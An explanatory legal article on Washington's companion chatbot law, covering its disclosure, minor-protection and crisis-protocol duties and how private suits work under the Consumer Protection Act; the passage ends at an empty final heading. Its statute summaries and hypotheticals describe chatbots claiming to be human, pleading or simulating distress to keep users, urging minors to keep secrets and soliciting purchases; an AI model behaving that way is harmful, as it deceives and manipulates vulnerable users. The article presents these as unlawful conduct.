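# Private lawsuits and yearly public disclosure under Washington's companion chatbot law (HB 2225)

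## What the law requires and how it is enforced

Washington's House Bill 2225 ("HB 2225" or "the Act") regulates AI companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user across sessions. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies that offer these chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation, and keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also publish that protocol, with a yearly count of how often they referred users to crisis help.

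One short section of the Act makes it enforceable through Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), a general 1961 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act provides no other way to enforce its chatbot rules. Much of the difficulty in bringing a claim under the Act comes from having to use the CPA.

### How the bill became law

Governor Ferguson requested the bill. In January 2026, his office's announcement, *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026* (2026), listed companion chatbot safeguards, meant to protect "particularly kids," among the measures he wanted from that year's session. The timing reflected concern about recent harm to teenagers. OPB (2026) reported that month that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had just settled lawsuits claiming that their chatbots led to mental health crises in teenagers, and that a case over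 a teenager's suicide and OpenAI's ChatGPT was still in court. Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats with minors after a teenager who had grown strongly attached to one of its chatbots ended his life.

Senator Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the governor's chatbot bill in the Senate, described it in Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) as "putting the industry on notice". Wellman's second proposal would have created civil liability for suicides linked to companion chatbots. HB 2225 has no such provision and does not give a family that loses a child a wrongful-death claim.

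Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill in the House with 30 cosponsors, one of them a Republican. According to the timeline in *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, a page by the bill tracker PRIA, the House passed the bill 69–28 on February 17, the Senate amended it on the floor and passed it 43–5 on March 6, and the House accepted the Senate's changes and passed the amended bill 74–21 on March 11. Both chambers adopted floor amendments, so text quoted from a January or February draft may not be in the final bill.

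Legislators disagreed over enforcement. On January 22, The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged the House technology committee to reject two proposals from Representative Barnard, the committee's ranking minority member, because both would weaken enforcement. It argued that many chatbot companies will ignore a law if they think they can get away with it, and that the Attorney General's office is short of money, so some of the enforcement has to come from private lawsuits. The next day the committee rejected an amendment, probably one of Barnard's, that Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI "companion chatbot" substitute after rejecting private-rights amendment* (2026), a machine-written meeting summary, calls a private-rights amendment.

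The Act is chapter 168 of the Laws of 2026, according to PRIA. The legislature directed that its first six sections form a new chapter in Title 19 of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), which also contains the CPA. The CPA is a separate chapter, and the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW*, which is the CPA, lists no section for the chatbot rules. A pleading can cite the session-law number regardless of what number the new chapter has in the code.

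### The duties

The law places its duties on the "operator", which is any person or entity that makes a companion chatbot available to users in Washington or controls access to it. The definition does not depend on where the company has its offices. The table follows the text of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026).

| Section | When it applies | What the operator must do |
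|---|---|---|
| 3 | All users | Give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued interaction. Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice. |
| 4, notices | The operator knows the user is under 18, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Give the notice at the start and at least every hour. Take the same measures against claims to be human. |
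| 4, content | Same | Take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue with minors. |
| 4, manipulation | Same | Take reasonable measures to prohibit manipulative engagement techniques, including eight listed ones. |
| 5(1)–(2) | All users | Maintain and implement a protocol that identifies expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm (eating disorders included), refers users to crisis resources such as a hotline or text line, and includes reasonable measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm. |
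| 5(3) | All operators | Publish the details of the protocol and the number of crisis referral notifications issued in the preceding calendar year, on the website and in the app. |

The eight techniques in Section 4 make up the most specific part of the Act:

- reminding or prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
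- mimicking a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a chat, cut down or delete the account
- output designed to promote isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
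- soliciting gifts or purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going

Some of these duties are specific, while others leave room for judgment. A chat log will usually show whether the three-hour notice appeared, but the parties can dispute whether an operator took "reasonable measures", since that depends on what it could have done. Section 5 bars an operator from offering the chatbot at all without the protocol, so an operator that lacks one is in violation from the first day, even if no user has mentioned suicide.

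*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts Washington among twelve states with a law of this type. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol. The paper finds that Washington's law is the strictest on chatbots that claim to be human, since several other states forbid such claims only when the user is a minor. Washington's disclosure rule, in Section 3 of the Act, applies to users of every age, although The Spokesman-Review's (2026) report on the signing described it as a rule for chatbots "targeted to minors".

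### What the Consumer Protection Act is

The CPA's central provision, RCW 19.86.020, outlaws unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices in any trade or commerce, but it does not list what counts as unfair. Elsewhere, the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* (2023) directs courts to construe the law liberally and to take guidance from federal courts and the Federal Trade Commission, which apply similar federal statutes.

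Private plaintiffs and the Attorney General can both enforce the law. A private right of action is an injured person's legal right to sue over a violation. Under the CPA's private right of action, *RCW 19.86.090*, any person "injured in his or her business or property" by a violation may sue for an order to stop it, actual damages, or both, and may recover costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The words "business or property" exclude bodily injury and emotional distress, which are the main harms in the teenage suicide cases that prompted the bill.

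The Attorney General can sue more easily because *RCW 19.86.080* has no "business or property" requirement. It lets the Attorney General sue in the name of the state, or on behalf of its residents, to stop a prohibited practice, and the court can order a company to return money it obtained through the practice. Under *RCW 19.86.140*, the state can also seek a civil penalty for each violation. Before filing suit, the Attorney General can serve a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can compel documents, written answers and oral testimony. The documents demanded from a chatbot company could include internal safety logs and the records behind a published referral count.

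State and private cases also affect each other. A private plaintiff who asks for an injunction must serve the Attorney General with a copy of the complaint, so the state will learn of many private suits. If the Attorney General sues over the same matter, the four-year time limit on private damages claims stops running while the state's case is pending. A final judgment for the state is prima facie evidence in later private suits, which means it proves the violation unless the company can rebut it. The CPA exempts consent judgments from this rule if the court makes no finding of illegality, so operators have a good reason to settle with the state early.

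### Section 6, phrase by phrase

Section 6 of the Act connects the chatbot duties to the CPA. Most of the phrases in its two sentences address a particular obstacle in CPA litigation.

A private CPA plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct harms the public interest, which keeps purely private disputes out of the statute. Under RCW 19.86.093, a plaintiff can do this by showing that the defendant violated a statute that either incorporates the CPA or contains a specific legislative declaration of public interest impact. Section 6 incorporates the CPA and also contains the legislature's finding that the practices covered by the Act are "matters vitally affecting the public interest". An operator therefore cannot defeat the public interest requirement by arguing that the case concerns one user and one odd conversation.

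Section 6 also declares that a violation is "not reasonable in relation to the development and preservation of business". This matters because the legislature stated in RCW 19.86.920 that the CPA does not prohibit practices that are reasonable in that relation. Without the declaration, an operator could argue that messages urging a fourteen-year-old to come back and talk are ordinary customer retention. The declaration removes that defence once the plaintiff has proved a violation.

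A violation is also "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce". Lawyers call this a per se violation because a plaintiff who proves that the operator broke the Act need not separately prove that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. An operator that never showed the three-hour notice has therefore committed an unfair or deceptive act even if the user knew the chatbot was software.

The words "an unfair method of competition" refer to the other prohibition in RCW 19.86.020. Consumers hardly need them, but competitors might. RCW 19.86.090 lets any person whose business is injured sue, so a company that built the required safeguards could claim that it lost customers to one that did not. No court has yet decided whether such a suit would work under the Act, and proving why customers left would be hard.

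Both sentences of section 6 operate "for the purpose of applying the consumer protection act". The section makes a violation of the chatbot rules enforceable under that statute, which already sets who can sue, what remedies are available and what limits apply. It does not create a separate right to sue. HB 2225 also does not bar other kinds of claim, such as negligence or product liability, but a plaintiff would have to prove the elements of those claims separately.

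The Act in effect carries a private right of action, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots with Private Right* (2026) and Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), both from law firms, describe it. The right comes from the CPA, so any restriction on CPA plaintiffs also applies to plaintiffs in chatbot cases. FindLaw's text of *Panag v. Farmers* sets out the five elements of a private CPA claim. Section 6 satisfies three of them once the plaintiff proves a violation of the Act. The plaintiff must still prove injury to business or property, and causation.

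Like HB 2225, more than 120 other Washington statutes make their own violations CPA violations, according to *State Consumer Protection Law*, a legal reference work. Two of the state's other laws show what the legislature could have added. The 2017 law on biometric identifiers has the same clause, but the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.030* (2024) adds that the chapter "may be enforced solely by the attorney general". HB 2225 has no such sentence, which is the best textual evidence that private plaintiffs can use it. The state's telephone solicitation statute, reproduced in ALFA International's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)*, has the CPA clause and also gives people a separate right to sue, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. HB 2225 has no such provision, so private plaintiffs who win are not guaranteed a minimum award.

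### What the Act leaves out

The Act gives no agency the power to write rules. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's Attorney General published proposed rules under that state's companion chatbot law in August 2026. Washington operators have no comparable process for asking what "reasonable measures" or "excessive praise" means. Judges will have to decide case by case, after the conduct has happened.

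The Act has no cure period, a set time in which a company can fix a problem after being told of it and so avoid a suit. An operator that adds a missing notice within the hour has still violated Section 3. The closest substitute is the CPA's assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop a practice. The Attorney General may accept or refuse the promise, which needs a superior court's approval and does not count as an admission.

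The legislature also did not provide statutory damages for users, meaning a fixed sum for each violation. A private plaintiff recovers actual damages and must prove the amount. The state collects the CPA's per-violation penalties.

Washington requires operators to post their disclosure publicly, but Section 5(3) does not require them to file it with an agency, and it sets no form or due date. The disclosure is yearly only because it must include the number of crisis referral notifications issued "in the preceding calendar year". Lawyers often refer to annual reporting under companion chatbot laws. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) uses the phrase for Washington, Oregon and California together, but notes that only California's operators send their reports to a state body, the Office of Suicide Prevention.

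No agency receives these disclosures, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a posting is missing or its number looks wrong. Journalists, researchers, plaintiffs' lawyers and the Attorney General's staff will have to check for themselves. What they find can matter in court because Section 6 covers any violation of the chapter, including violations of Section 5(3). An operator that never posts its figure has committed an unfair or deceptive act under the CPA, as has one that omits the notice that its chatbot is not human.

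## Deciding whether a chatbot is covered and whether a duty was broken

In every claim under the Act, the plaintiff has to show that the product is an AI companion chatbot, that the defendant is its operator, and that the defendant broke one of the duties in Sections 3 to 5. Defendants will often contest coverage first, because a company whose product falls outside the definition owes none of those duties.

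### The definition

The Washington State Legislature's final text defines an AI companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Nearly every chatbot built on a large language model meets the first two criteria, so most arguments over coverage will be about whether the chatbot can sustain a relationship.

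The words "is able to" make this a test of what the system can do. A chatbot can meet it even if the operator advertises it as a study aid or most customers only ask for recipes. The Act does not define "relationship". Memory will probably be the main evidence of one, since a bot that forgets the user after every chat can hardly sustain a relationship. But memory alone may not be enough. Few people would say they have a relationship with a pharmacy's refill bot, even if it remembers their prescription for years.

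California's 2025 law has a similar definition. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, calls both definitions "capability-based" and warns that they may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship. California's definition also refers to a system's ability to meet a user's "social needs". This phrase seems to add a condition, which would make Washington's definition the wider of the two, though Gluck thinks it may instead widen California's law. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

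### The four exclusions

Section 2 takes four kinds of product out of the definition:

- bots that a business uses only for its operations, productivity and source analysis, internal research, technical assistance or customer service, subject to a condition about relationships and emotions
- video game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
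- stand-alone smart speakers with a voice assistant, subject to a similar condition
- narrowly tailored teaching tools that serve only curriculum-aligned objectives and offer no open-ended companionship

Most businesses will rely on the customer-service exclusion. It applies if the bot "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses. The natural reading is that a bot loses the exclusion only if it does both. The smart-speaker exclusion supports this reading because it uses "or" where the customer-service exclusion uses "and", so a speaker loses its exclusion by doing either one. On this reading, the Act does not cover a service bot that infuriates customers but keeps no relationship with them, or one that recalls a customer's orders for years but produces nothing likely to elicit an emotional response.

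*Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* (Pinto and Nalaschi, 2026) points out that the relationship condition repeats part of the definition. A bot needs the exclusion only if it can already sustain a relationship, so most cases will depend on the emotional responses, and the Act does not explain what counts as emotional or how to measure it. The condition and the definition differ slightly, because the definition covers bots that are able to sustain a relationship, while the exclusion depends on whether they do. A retailer that builds on a capable model but sets it to forget each customer could use that difference to claim the exclusion.

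The game exclusion depends on the word "cannot". A game character that runs on a general language model will probably not qualify if players can get it to talk about depression, even if the studio instructed it to discuss only the game.

BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) takes the exclusions as evidence that the legislature wanted a narrow definition. The exclusions do show that legislators were mainly worried about emotional and open-ended conversation. But they also suggest that the definition is broad, because a customer-service bot would not need an exclusion if the definition did not otherwise cover it.

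### Operators and users

The definition of an operator has no revenue threshold or minimum number of users, so a hobbyist who puts a companion app online is covered.

Early drafts also covered anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot, but the House removed that word. An AI lab that only sells access to its model can now argue that the app company is the operator. The plaintiff might reply that the lab "controls access" because it can cut the app off. That argument seems weak, because the lab controls access to its model and not to the finished chatbot. App stores are a harder case because they make apps available in the ordinary sense of the words, and the Act does not exempt them.

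A user is a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not an operator, developer or their agent. Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the Act does not cover internal business tools used by employees, or sales from one business to another. That is probably right for ordinary office work, but the definition depends on how the person uses the chatbot, not on who bought the licence. An employee who spends evenings talking to the company's assistant about a divorce might therefore still be a user.

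The Act does not define "users in this state" either. The phrase does not mention residence, so a tourist in Seattle seems to qualify, while a Spokane resident on holiday in Idaho may not. A company that lets people in Washington sign up makes its chatbot available to them even if it never advertised there.

### What changed between the drafts

The bill's scope changed a lot in about two months. The Washington State Legislature's original *House Bill 2225* (2026) defined a companion chatbot as one that simulated a human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted personal or emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The House committee's rewrite, *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), stated explicitly that a chatbot had to do all three to count as a companion.

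The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), the Senate version of HB 2225, still had the old definition when it left committee. A floor amendment by Senator Wellman, which FastDemocracy dates to February 12, replaced it with the current one. The House passed HB 2225 with the same definition five days later.

| Subject | Original bill | First House substitute | Final Act |
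|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Memory, unprompted personal questions and ongoing personal dialogue | The same, with "all of the following" made explicit | Human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship |
| Underlying general-purpose models | Exempt, unless offered as a companion or behaving as one | Same | No exemption |
| Claims to be human | No rule | Operator must "prohibit and prevent" them | Reasonable measures |
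| Manipulation of minors | Operator must prohibit it; three examples | Operator must prohibit it; four examples | Reasonable measures; eight examples |
| Self-harm content | Operator must prevent content "encouraging or describing" it | Same | Reasonable measures against content encouraging it or describing how to do it |
| "Knows" a user is a minor | No definition | Includes the operator's inferences about age | No definition |

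These changes matter most for general assistants such as ChatGPT. Under the old test, the company behind an assistant with memory could have argued that the assistant only answers questions and never asks unprompted ones, but that argument is no longer available. The exemption for underlying general-purpose models is also gone. The Senate kept it in its own bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), but legislators had both versions available and enacted the one without it. The exemption would mainly have helped model suppliers, who must now rely on the definition of "operator". It would not have helped an assistant that behaved as a companion.

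A summary of the law may describe an earlier version, so it helps to check. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), published after the signing, still defines a companion by a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", a phrase from the abandoned drafts. Oregon, unlike Washington, kept a version of the three-part test, as Gluck's chart shows, so Washington's law may cover a product that Oregon's does not.

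### How a plaintiff shows a breach

A company's effort to comply does not matter for the fixed duties, such as the timed notices and the yearly publication, but even these leave some room for argument. The drafts required a notice at every new session, while the final text requires one only "at the beginning of the interaction". An operator whose app keeps one endless chat thread might claim that the interaction began months ago. The definition provides a good answer, because it refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", so one interaction must be shorter than the whole relationship. It is less clear how long a user must be away before a new interaction begins, or whether a pause resets the three-hour clock. The Act also does not define "clear and conspicuous".

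The content duties, by contrast, require only "reasonable measures" in the version that the Washington State Legislature published after the House floor vote. The House committee's draft required an operator to "prohibit and prevent" claims to be human, so a single such claim could have been a violation. The later version also softened the rules on manipulation and self-harm content in this way, while the rule on sexual content with minors had the "reasonable measures" wording from the start. An absolute ban would have been very hard to meet, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and no filter catches everything.

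As a result, one bad message is evidence of a breach but does not prove it. The plaintiff must show that the operator's precautions fell short. Useful evidence would include tests the company ran before release, earlier complaints, safeguards it considered and rejected, and what competitors achieved at similar cost. The company holds most of this evidence, so a plaintiff with only a chat log has a weak case until discovery.

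The crisis protocol involves two kinds of duty. An operator need only use "reasonable methods" to identify suicidal expressions, not the "evidence-based" methods that Gluck finds in the California and Oregon laws. But the protocol must also provide responses that refer users to crisis resources, and the Act does not qualify this requirement with the word "reasonable". The operator must implement the protocol as well as write it, so a user who received no referral after the system flagged their message has a stronger claim than a user whose message the system missed.

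Two late changes narrowed what the protocol must address. The Senate replaced the House version's "expressions of harm", which could have included threats against other people, with self-harm. The content rule now targets instructions and encouragement, so a chatbot may discuss self-harm with someone who is trying to stop. The legislature also dropped a proposed notice that the chatbot is not a health care professional, so a plaintiff cannot base a claim on the missing notice.

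Under the manipulation rules, "excessive praise", outputs that promote isolation and statements against taking breaks count only if they are "designed to" have a specified effect. Because no employee designs each of a language model's replies, plaintiffs will look for evidence of design in the system's instructions, its training goals and the company's engagement targets. The other examples do not include the words "designed to", so a chatbot that mimics a romantic partner, or encourages a minor to keep something from a parent, has used a listed technique whatever the company intended. The plaintiff must still show that the company's measures to prevent these techniques were inadequate.

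### When an operator "knows" that a user is a minor

The final Act defines neither "knows" nor "directed to minors", the two phrases that decide whether Section 4 applies.

The first House substitute defined "knows" to include all information and inferences known to the operator about a person's age, such as an age given in a chat or one the operator assigned to the user for advertising. Both chambers later removed this definition. Operators will argue that the legislature rejected knowledge by inference. Plaintiffs can answer that a company knows what is in its own records even without the definition. BakerHostetler thinks a broad reading could cover minors who give their age in a chat or hint at it in a profile, and expects courts to hear narrower readings too.

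In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, Jon Pincus, who runs the Nexus of Privacy newsletter and wanted a stronger law, took the word to mean actual knowledge. This is probably the better reading, since Oregon's law adds "or has reason to believe" and Washington's does not. An age listed on an account should count as actual knowledge. It is much less clear what counts when a fourteen-year-old mentions eighth grade to a chatbot in a conversation that no employee reads. The software has processed the sentence, but a court would have to decide whether that means the company knows the user's age.

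The phrase "directed to minors" partly fills the gap, because it does not depend on what the operator knows about any one user. Gluck expects it to cover services whose features or marketing appeal to children. Without agency rules, a court might borrow from the federal children's privacy rule, which lists factors such as subject matter and animated characters for deciding whether a site is "directed to children". But those factors concern children under 13, and a product for sixteen-year-olds can look much like one for adults.

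The Act does not require operators to check ages, but Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate them, according to Tobey and colleagues. An operator in Washington may owe fewer duties if it avoids learning its users' ages. Gluck suggests that some companies may show every user the hourly notice, which would satisfy the timing rule but not the limits on sexual content and manipulation.

### Three examples

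The first example is a role-play app whose characters remember the user and act as friends or partners. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that millions of people use chatbots this way. The app easily meets the definition, and calling it a game does not exempt it if the characters will talk about anything. A romantic storyline with an adult is lawful because the manipulation rules protect only minors. If the account gives the user's age as fifteen, the operator must have reasonable measures to prevent the same storyline.

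Role-play with adults also raises a problem, because Section 3's rule on claims to be human has no exception for fiction. If a character introduces itself as a human nurse, the operator could argue that the user knows the nurse is a character. A court might accept that argument for dialogue inside a story, but probably not if the user steps out of the story to ask whether they are talking to a real person and the chatbot insists that it is human.

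A general assistant with memory is harder to classify. Its operator would point to the legislature's findings, which describe "digital companionship", and argue that remembering someone's job and writing style is not a relationship. The plaintiff would rely on the statute's text and legislative history, and argue that the assistant talks like a person, remembers the user and can discuss a breakup over several weeks. The exclusion for productivity tools would help the operator little because it covers only bots with no other use. Pinto and Nalaschi think the definition could cover many common chatbots that recognize users between sessions. The law seems more likely than not to cover such an assistant, and an operator that assumes otherwise risks having no compliant protocol or notices.

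The third product is a retailer's service bot that tracks orders and handles returns. If it treats each chat as new, it probably falls outside the definition. If it greets returning customers by name and remembers their sizes, the retailer may need the exclusion. A customer's anger over a refused refund does not end the exclusion unless the bot also sustains a relationship. The retailer is more likely to lose the exclusion if it gives the bot a personality that asks about the customer's weekend and says it missed them. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies using chatbots to build brand loyalty may turn them into companions in this way. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) says lawsuits may test where customer service ends. BakerHostetler advises installing safeguards that stop users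 from forming an ongoing relationship with such a bot.

### The objection that the rules are too vague

Industry groups and free-market advocates argued that companies could not tell what the bill required. (Whether the wording is unconstitutionally vague is a separate defence.) In a January 21 letter on the Senate bill, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the breadth of "operator", the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions", a "reasonable person" test for the notice, and the open-ended list of manipulative techniques. It predicted that some services would shut minors out to be safe.

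The legislature dealt with much of this. It removed "develops" from the definition of "operator" and deleted the phrase about questions. It also dropped the reasonable-person test, so operators no longer have to guess whether a user might take the bot for a human. But the new definition makes the bill more likely to cover wellness apps that respond to users' goals, which CCIA had also asked about. The list of techniques is now longer and still not exhaustive, although a technique counts only if it causes the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user.

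Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony dated February 26, came after most of these changes, so it applies better to the final text. The libertarian think tank argued that the terms "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" would lead to litigation over tone, context and intent, and that uncertainty about "knows" would push companies to collect more personal data. It called the notice and the crisis protocol far more concrete. It proposed a defence for operators that take reasonable steps to give the notice, stop the bot from claiming to be human, and refer suicidal users to help.

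The legislature did not adopt that defence, but under the phrase "reasonable measures", an operator's serious efforts to control what its chatbot says already count in its favour. The proposed defence also would not have applied to the rules on sexual content and manipulation, which contain the phrases the Reason Foundation found too vague. The foundation's objection remains fair, because an operator can read the eight examples and still not know how much praise is excessive, and it may have to wait for a court to decide.

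More precise rules would also have been easier to evade. In January The Nexus of Privacy warned that a developer could avoid the original definition by having its chatbot make leading statements instead of asking questions. The legislature later removed the requirement that made this possible. Pincus also wanted the manipulation rules to protect adults, as did several researchers who testified on the Senate bill. The legislature did not adopt that proposal, so an adult whose companion chatbot pleads with them not to log off has no claim under Section 4 unless the chatbot is directed to minors.

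## Bringing a private claim

A private plaintiff sues under RCW 19.86.090, the CPA's section on private suits, and must prove everything that any other CPA plaintiff has to prove. Showing that an operator broke the Act is not enough to win. No court has applied the Act yet, so the Washington Supreme Court's decisions in other CPA cases are the best guide to how a claim will go.

### The five elements

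In the main precedent, a couple who owned a stable took out a loan, and a title company handled the closing, which transferred the stable's land into the couple's own names. About a year later, their attorney found that the transfer had created a tax liability of about $3,500. The couple sued, arguing that the company's closing agent should have warned them. The trial judge found that they had suffered no injury but still awarded them about $45,000 in attorney's fees, expert fees and costs.

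The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *Hangman Ridge Training Stables, Inc. v. Safeco Title Ins. Co.* (1986). Justice Brachtenbach's opinion held that a private plaintiff must establish five elements and cannot recover fees if any of them is missing. Courts had previously required only the first three. Justice Gordon McCloud repeated the five elements in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* in April 2026.

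| Element | How a plaintiff proves it under the Act |
|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive act or practice | By proving a violation of the Act |
| In trade or commerce | By proving a violation of the Act |
| Affecting the public interest | By proving a violation of the Act |
| Injury to business or property | With evidence of an economic loss |
| Causation | With evidence that the violation led to that loss |

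Section 6 of the Act satisfies the first three elements. Brachtenbach thought the usual term, "per se violation", was imprecise and replaced it with two others. A "per se unfair trade practice" satisfies the first two elements, and "per se public interest" satisfies the third. Section 6 provides both, though some statutes provide only one.

*Hangman Ridge* also left it to the legislature to decide which statutory violations are unfair per se. The court had earlier treated conduct as unfair because it was illegal and against public policy. A plaintiff therefore cannot prove a per se violation by showing that a chatbot broke California's law or the company's own safety policy, although either fact might help prove an ordinary unfair or deceptive act.

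Washington's Supreme Court considered a clause almost identical to Section 6 in *Wright v. Lyft, Inc* (2017). Kenneth Wright received a text message offering a free Lyft ride and sued under the state's law on commercial emails and texts, which uses the CPA in the same way as HB 2225. Both sides accepted that a violation of that law satisfied the first three elements of a CPA claim. The court excused Wright from proving the other two, injury and causation, but only because the law awards recipients at least $500 for an unlawful message without any conditions. HB 2225 sets no such sum, so a chatbot user cannot rely on that part of the decision.

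*Wright* also makes it harder to sue without relying on the CPA. A user whose only harm is distress might ask a court to find an implied right to sue directly under HB 2225, which would avoid the CPA's "business or property" limit. Wright made a similar argument about text messages. The court rejected it because the legislature had meant recipients to sue under the CPA, and it saw no reason to create a remedy "where one already exists". A distressed chatbot user could reply that the CPA gives them no remedy, but a court would probably treat the legislature's choice of the CPA as final because the legislature knew its limits.

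The right to sue comes from RCW 19.86.090, which requires an injury, so a person who merely notices a violation has no claim. Some descriptions of the Act make suing sound easier than it is. BakerHostetler cites RCW 19.86.093 as the source of the private right of action, but that section, in the Washington State Legislature's text, concerns only the public interest element. Sanford (2026), in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*, told readers that anyone could sue "if they feel a company isn't compliant".

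### What causation requires

In the leading case on causation, a business called Indoor Billboard sued Integra Telecom under the CPA over a surcharge that Integra had added to its customers' telephone bills. Indoor Billboard argued that having paid the surcharge was enough to show causation. Integra argued that Indoor Billboard had to show that it relied on something Integra did.

The court accepted neither position in *Indoor Billboard/Washington, Inc. v. Integra Telecom of Washington, Inc.* (2007). Justice Fairhurst's opinion adopted the ordinary test of proximate cause from the state's pattern jury instructions, which requires the plaintiff to show that the loss would not have happened but for the unfair or deceptive act. Payment is relevant evidence but does not by itself prove causation, and whether the plaintiff must prove reliance depends on the kind of deception and the parties' relationship.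 Four years later, in *Schnall v. AT&T Wireless Servs., Inc.*, the justices disagreed about a nationwide class action, but Justice Chambers noted in dissent that both sides wanted the trial court to reconsider the CPA claims under *Indoor Billboard*.

This test is easy to confuse with the rule for the first element. A plaintiff can show that an act was deceptive by proving that it could deceive a substantial portion of the public, without proving that it fooled anyone, as the Washington Supreme Court explained in *Young v. Toyota Motor Sales* (2020). Under HB 2225, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove even that. But a user who was never fooled will often struggle to show that a deceptive chatbot caused them any loss.

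Reliance is especially hard to prove when the claim concerns an omission, because nobody can easily prove how they would have reacted to a message they never saw. Murray (2005) argued in *Proving Cause in Fact Under Washington's Consumer Protection Act* that courts should presume reliance and let the defendant rebut it. This presumption would greatly help plaintiffs who complain of missing chatbot notices, and they will probably ask for it.

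### Three breaches compared

The useful question in any of these cases is what would have happened if the operator had complied.

Suppose an adult uses a companion app that charges by the message. He sees the required notice when he starts, talks for five hours without seeing it again, and spends $60 in the last two. The operator clearly violated the law by not repeating the notice after three hours. But he has to show that seeing the same notice again would have made him stop, or at least spend less. If notices on other days never shortened his sessions, this one probably would not have either, and that may decide the case. His best evidence might be in the company's files. If the company tested the notice before launch and found that people who saw it logged off sooner, he can argue that he would have done the same. Without evidence like that, his private claim over a missed three-hour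 notice is weak.

A chatbot that claims to be human can give a plaintiff a much better case. Suppose a woman asks her chatbot whether she is talking to a real person. It says yes, and a few minutes later she spends $200 on a gift it has asked for. She can testify that she would never have bought a gift for software, and the order of the messages supports her account. The operator will point out that she saw a notice at the start of the chat. She will answer that she asked because she was unsure, and that the chatbot contradicted the notice.

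Because Section 3 requires only "reasonable measures" against claims to be human, the plaintiff must also show that such measures would have prevented the answer she received. If it took an hour of elaborate role-play to produce, the operator can plausibly argue that no filter would have caught it. That argument is much less convincing if she plainly asked whether the chatbot was human, since the Act specifically mentions claims made in reply to that question and any sensible test would include it.

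Lacking a self-harm protocol is the most serious of the three violations and often the hardest to connect to a loss. Suppose a user repeatedly tells a chatbot that he wants to die, receives no referral, and loses income after a suicide attempt. He would have to show that a compliant protocol would have recognized his messages and referred him to a hotline, that he would have contacted it, and that the contact would have prevented the attempt. Whether the lost income counts as an injury to business or property is a separate problem.

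*Hangman Ridge* involved a similar series of causal steps. The stable's owners argued that, if warned, they would have consulted a tax adviser and then restructured the deal to avoid the tax. The court called this "too tenuous", mainly because the lender had required the transfer that created the tax. But it distinguished an earlier negligence case, *Bowers v. Transamerica*, in which an escrow agent failed to tell some sellers to get independent advice. Any competent lawyer would have told them not to accept an unsecured promise of payment, and they lost $30,000 when the buyer defaulted. A claim that depends on many causal steps can therefore succeed if evidence supports each one. In a claim over a missing protocol, the plaintiff would probably need expert evidence on how people respond to crisis referrals, and evidence about this user, such as whether he had sought help before.

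A plaintiff who wants only a refund might make a simpler argument. Because Section 5 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol, a subscriber could argue that an operator following the law would not have offered the chatbot, and the subscriber would not have paid for it. The operator would answer that it would have added a protocol and charged the same price. That answer seems stronger if a protocol was cheap and quick to build, and weaker if the operator had considered one and decided that it could not launch on time with it.

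A loss may be easiest to link to a violation under the rules for minors, because one of the manipulative techniques they list is a request for money. If a character tells a fifteen-year-old that it will disappear unless the teenager buys more credits, and the teenager buys them a minute later, the chat log and receipt provide most of the evidence the plaintiff needs. The plaintiff must still prove that the operator knew the user's age or directed the chatbot to minors, and that reasonable measures would have stopped the message.

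### Who may sue, and in which court

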